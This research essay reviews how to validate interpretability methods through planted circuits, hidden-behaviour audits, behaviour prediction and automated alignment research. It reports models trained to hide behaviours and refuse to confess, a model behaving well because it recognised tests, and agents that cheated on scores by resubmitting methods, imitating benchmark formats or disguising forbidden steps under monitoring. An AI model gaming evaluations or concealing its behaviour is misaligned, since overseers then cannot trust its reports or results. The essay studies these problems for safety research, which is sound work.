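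Training against this reward could produce methods that look nothing like circuits or dictionaries. Reviewers would not need to find these methods plausible, because they could check whether the score had risen without knowing about concepts such as induction heads.

The scheme works only for tasks with answers that a program can check reliably, so it is hard to apply to questions such as whether a model is pursuing a hidden long-term goal. If a language model graded the answers instead, training would eventually exploit the grader's biases. The winning methods might also be a collection of separate tricks that predict behaviour without explaining the model. Researchers have tried several simpler tests based on the same idea.

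### Planting the answer in advance

Researchers can build a known mechanism into a network and score an explanation of the network against it. Tracr, for example, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. But as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*, the result is very unlike a trained network. Most of its weights and activations are zero, and it has no superposition.

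Gupta and colleagues trained 86 transformers to implement known circuits. At each training step, they copied a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another, made the matching change in the intended algorithm, and penalised any difference between the two outputs. Components outside the intended circuit could still take over part of the computation, so they also swapped activations in those components and penalised any change in the transformer's output.

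They used 16 of these models and a planted IOI circuit to compare methods for finding circuits. ACDC, an automated search, clearly beat one version of subnetwork probing ($p \approx 0.0004$). An earlier comparison using circuits that people had worked out by hand was much less clear. Edge attribution patching, a fast method, did poorly, but a refined version was a strong competitor to ACDC.

Researchers can plant behaviours as well as circuits. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator then had to find each model's hidden behaviour. The investigator's most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the target, so they mainly tested its behaviour.

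Planted mechanisms may be unlike the ones that ordinary training produces. *AuditBench* gives some reason for this concern, because the investigator had more success with models trained on synthetic documents than with models trained on demonstrations. Stronger training against confession also made the task harder. An auditing tool's score therefore depends partly on how the researchers planted the behaviour.

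Gupta and colleagues have evidence that their models with planted circuits behave more like ordinarily trained models than Tracr's do. On 11 tasks, they removed the components that ACDC had rejected and measured accuracy. These accuracies correlated better with those of ordinarily trained models than Tracr's did. However, each of their models performs a single task and has too few features to show superposition. Their IOI circuit is also simplified, apparently without backup name movers, so a method could find it perfectly and still be misled by the backups in GPT-2 small. Although failure on a planted circuit is a good reason to distrust a method, success is therefore weaker evidence that the method will work on a learned circuit.

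### Predicting what the model will do

Researchers can also test an explanation of any model by using it to predict behaviour they have not yet seen. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly when the inputs changed. The usual predictor is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer.

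For the IOI task, researchers started with the hypothesis that the model works out whether the right name came first or second, then outputs the name in that position. They located the activations that encode the position. To test a new sentence, they copied those activations from it into several sentences that the model already handled correctly. If the model then picked the name in the corresponding position, the new sentence had probably triggered the usual mechanism, so they predicted that the model would answer it correctly.

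The score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. On familiar sentences, the method scored 0.999 and confidence scored 0.935. When the names came from another language, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. The method still scored 0.997, but confidence's score fell to 0.767. The method was the best predictor on eight of ten such changes across five tasks. It scored lower than confidence on an instruction-following task where the length changed (0.860 versus 0.931).

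This test works whether or not anyone finds the explanation convincing, but someone has to supply the explanation. Huang and colleagues took theirs from earlier research. On multiple-choice exam questions, where the mechanism is only partly known, the method did slightly worse than confidence on familiar inputs (0.785 against 0.810). An AI agent could instead propose the mechanism, and researchers could score it the same way.

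The experiment also shows why a successful intervention may not be enough. Swapping some early-layer representations had strong effects, but those representations were poor predictors of whether the model would be right, probably because the model computes them equally well before right and wrong answers.

### Being useful compared with a simple baseline

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team would instead ground its research in measurable tasks linked to safety goals (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls these "proxy tasks" and recommends trying the simplest methods first, including reading what a model writes while it reasons.

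Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being tested, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple steering, despite years of work on finding cleaner directions. A reviewer can understand the result without knowing how Claude represents a test, but she should ask whether subtracting an unrelated direction has the same effect.

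The team came to this view partly because of its own work on SAEs. It spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately and sparsely, and later concluded that it had learned little from this about whether SAEs were useful. Testing SAEs on detecting harmful requests was more informative. Smith and colleagues found that training a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction, instead of on the original activations, lowered the probe's score by about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.04 to 0.05 on new ones. The SAE had discarded information that mattered mostly on new prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple baselines could also match SAEs at spotting poor-quality data, which had looked like one of SAEs' strengths.

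*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* leaves GPT-2 small and toy models off its list of recommended settings because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that do not generalise. It predicts that most safety-relevant contributions from studying models far from future systems will be evidence about which methods work. This is an experienced team's judgement, not a measurement, but it supports the idea that knowledge of methods transfers better than knowledge of mechanisms.

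### Automated alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, scored AI-produced research almost entirely by its results. Their agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief). Five agents worked in parallel on each failure. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and receive a score on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

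$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The overall score was the geometric mean of the share of each gap closed. A method that closes 90% of one gap and 10% of another scores 30%, and a method that makes no improvement on one of the benchmarks scores zero. The researchers rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

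For all ten failures, the top-ranked method outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of them, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's capabilities, so the human baseline was weak. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%. Those figures compare the agents' best methods with the average human idea, and the agents' best was only 20% better than the best human one. People also had a single attempt, while the agents'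 result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues do not treat the human and agent results as a direct comparison.

They also tested whether starting from human ideas helped. Thirty runs that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Once an agent could try many methods and score each one, a researcher's sense of where to begin apparently added little. But this tests intuition for generating ideas, whereas premise 5 is about judging them. All the agents also drew on published human research, and 98% of the methods for sycophancy built on one published approach.

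The experiment is only indirect evidence about interpretability because it did not require the agents to explain a model. Some of their methods did use the model's internals. For jailbreaks, agents edited the direction associated with refusal, and for sycophancy they used steering to produce cleaner training examples. The benchmarks could measure whether these methods worked, but not whether either direction represented what the agents thought it did. Benchmarks can score a claim that steering makes a model more honest on certain tests, but they can score the claim that an attention head copies names only if someone first derives a measurable prediction from it.

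### Good scores for the wrong reasons

A method can meet a metric without achieving its purpose. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example using synthetic data with known features. Three of four leading kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The reconstruction alone would not have revealed this failure.

Agents can also cheat to raise their scores, so Chen and colleagues had to check how the agents reached their results as well as score them. A Claude monitor checked each method's code before it ran, and the researchers then searched the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating. They confirmed 39 cases. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. Other agents had imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or disguised a forbidden step. None of the 39 became a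 reported method, but the monitor may have missed other cases.

The usual safeguard is to hide some tests from the agent. Chen and colleagues did this with one benchmark for each failure and with Petri, a tool that simulates difficult conversations to provoke misaligned behaviour. In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and reached a score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This experiment is closer to the situation in which people would most need such tests, but Petri was the target of the optimisation, so the 65% is less independent than the earlier results.

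Hidden tests also cover only the failures that someone thought to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research on hard-to-supervise tasks could look compelling but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such tasks and that some rare or new failures have no benchmark.

### Who chooses the test

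People still have to decide what to measure, and reasonable choices can conflict. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez would judge an explanation by whether it helps an expert catch a mistake. In his example, a doctor learns that a model linked a patient's fatigue to iron deficiency because the deficiency is common in that age group, and realises that this patient is an exception. He warns that a system optimised to predict behaviour might produce explanations that sound right but do not help anyone catch such mistakes.

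*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more generally to the emphasis on downstream metrics. Methods that use a model's internals have to compete with baselines that avoid that extra work, so the research that survives is whatever improved the metric, even if it taught nobody anything. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* offers a partial answer by arguing that a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, researchers might have to find a goal that colleagues have hidden in a model, or test a prediction that follows from their explanation. Whether this answers the objection in practice depends on how often researchers choose such tasks when easier ones are available.

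Much of designing a good test is knowing methods. A researcher needs to find a strong baseline, hold back some data, and use more than one benchmark. Chen and colleagues found that results optimised for a single benchmark did not generalise. None of these steps requires an idea of how the model works.

Other choices do draw on ideas about mechanisms. Huang and colleagues changed the language of the names because a general procedure for finding the right name should not depend on their language. Someone has to know that backup heads are possible before they can plant a circuit that exposes the weakness of ablation. A lie detector might work only when the model writes "I should lie now", and a researcher designing a harder test has to imagine how a model could deceive without writing that.

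But a test designer can use such ideas as guesses. If a larger model has no backup heads, testing for them only wastes some compute. A reviewer who rejects a correct result because she expected backup heads does more harm. The remaining danger is a mechanism nobody has imagined, because no test will cover it and good scores on the other tests will look reassuring. Explicit tests therefore weaken premise 5 for claims with measurable consequences, but experience is still useful for choosing what to test.

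### Checking transfer from one size to the next

Researchers can also test whether findings transfer by using a small model to predict results in larger ones, then counting how many predictions hold. Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment does something similar for the importance of components, but the test works for any precisely stated finding.

Suppose a researcher studies Pythia-160M on several tasks that nobody has compared across sizes, and writes down 40 predictions about mechanisms. One might be that ablating the previous-token heads will cut performance on a task by at least half. Each prediction needs a threshold like this, and she should store the list where she cannot edit it. Chen and colleagues' agents likewise had to store a description of each method where they could not edit it before they saw the method's score.

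She first tests the predictions on another copy of Pythia-160M with a different random seed, to see how many fail when the size has not changed. She then moves to larger models. To estimate how many predictions would come true by luck, she repeats the tests on randomly chosen heads from the same layers. If $H$ is the hit rate and $H_0$ is the rate for random heads, then

$$\text{skill} = \frac{H-H_0}{1-H_0}$$

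is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for luck. The figures below are invented, with $H_0$ set at 50% for every model.

| Tested on | Size relative to the first model | Correct predictions | Hit rate | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, new seed | 1 | 36 of 40 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Pythia-410M | 2.6 | 34 of 40 | 85% | 0.70 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8.8 | 28 of 40 | 70% | 0.40 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 43 | 22 of 40 | 55% | 0.10 |

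With 40 independent predictions, the last hit rate has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so it could easily be luck. Predictions about the same circuit will tend to succeed or fail together, so the real uncertainty is larger. Between the 410-million and 6.9-billion-parameter models, the hit rate falls by about 25 points for each tenfold increase in size. If that continued, it would reach 50% at about 11 billion parameters, and findings from the smallest model would be no guide to models larger than that. If the hit rate levelled off at 80%, extrapolating would be much better justified.

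The starting size may matter as well as the gap between sizes. Going from Pythia-2.8B to Pythia-6.9B is about the same relative increase as going from 160 million to 410 million parameters. A higher hit rate for the larger pair would suggest that models become more predictable from one another as they grow, and that tests on the smallest models understate how well findings transfer between larger ones.

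The reviewer should keep a separate count for predictions about methods, such as a prediction that at least a third of the labels based on top activations will fail on a second dataset. Chen and colleagues' results already provide a few entries for training methods. The prediction that a method would still help on a larger model was correct for all ten failures, but any improvement counted as a success, and the larger models were less than five times the size of the smaller ones.
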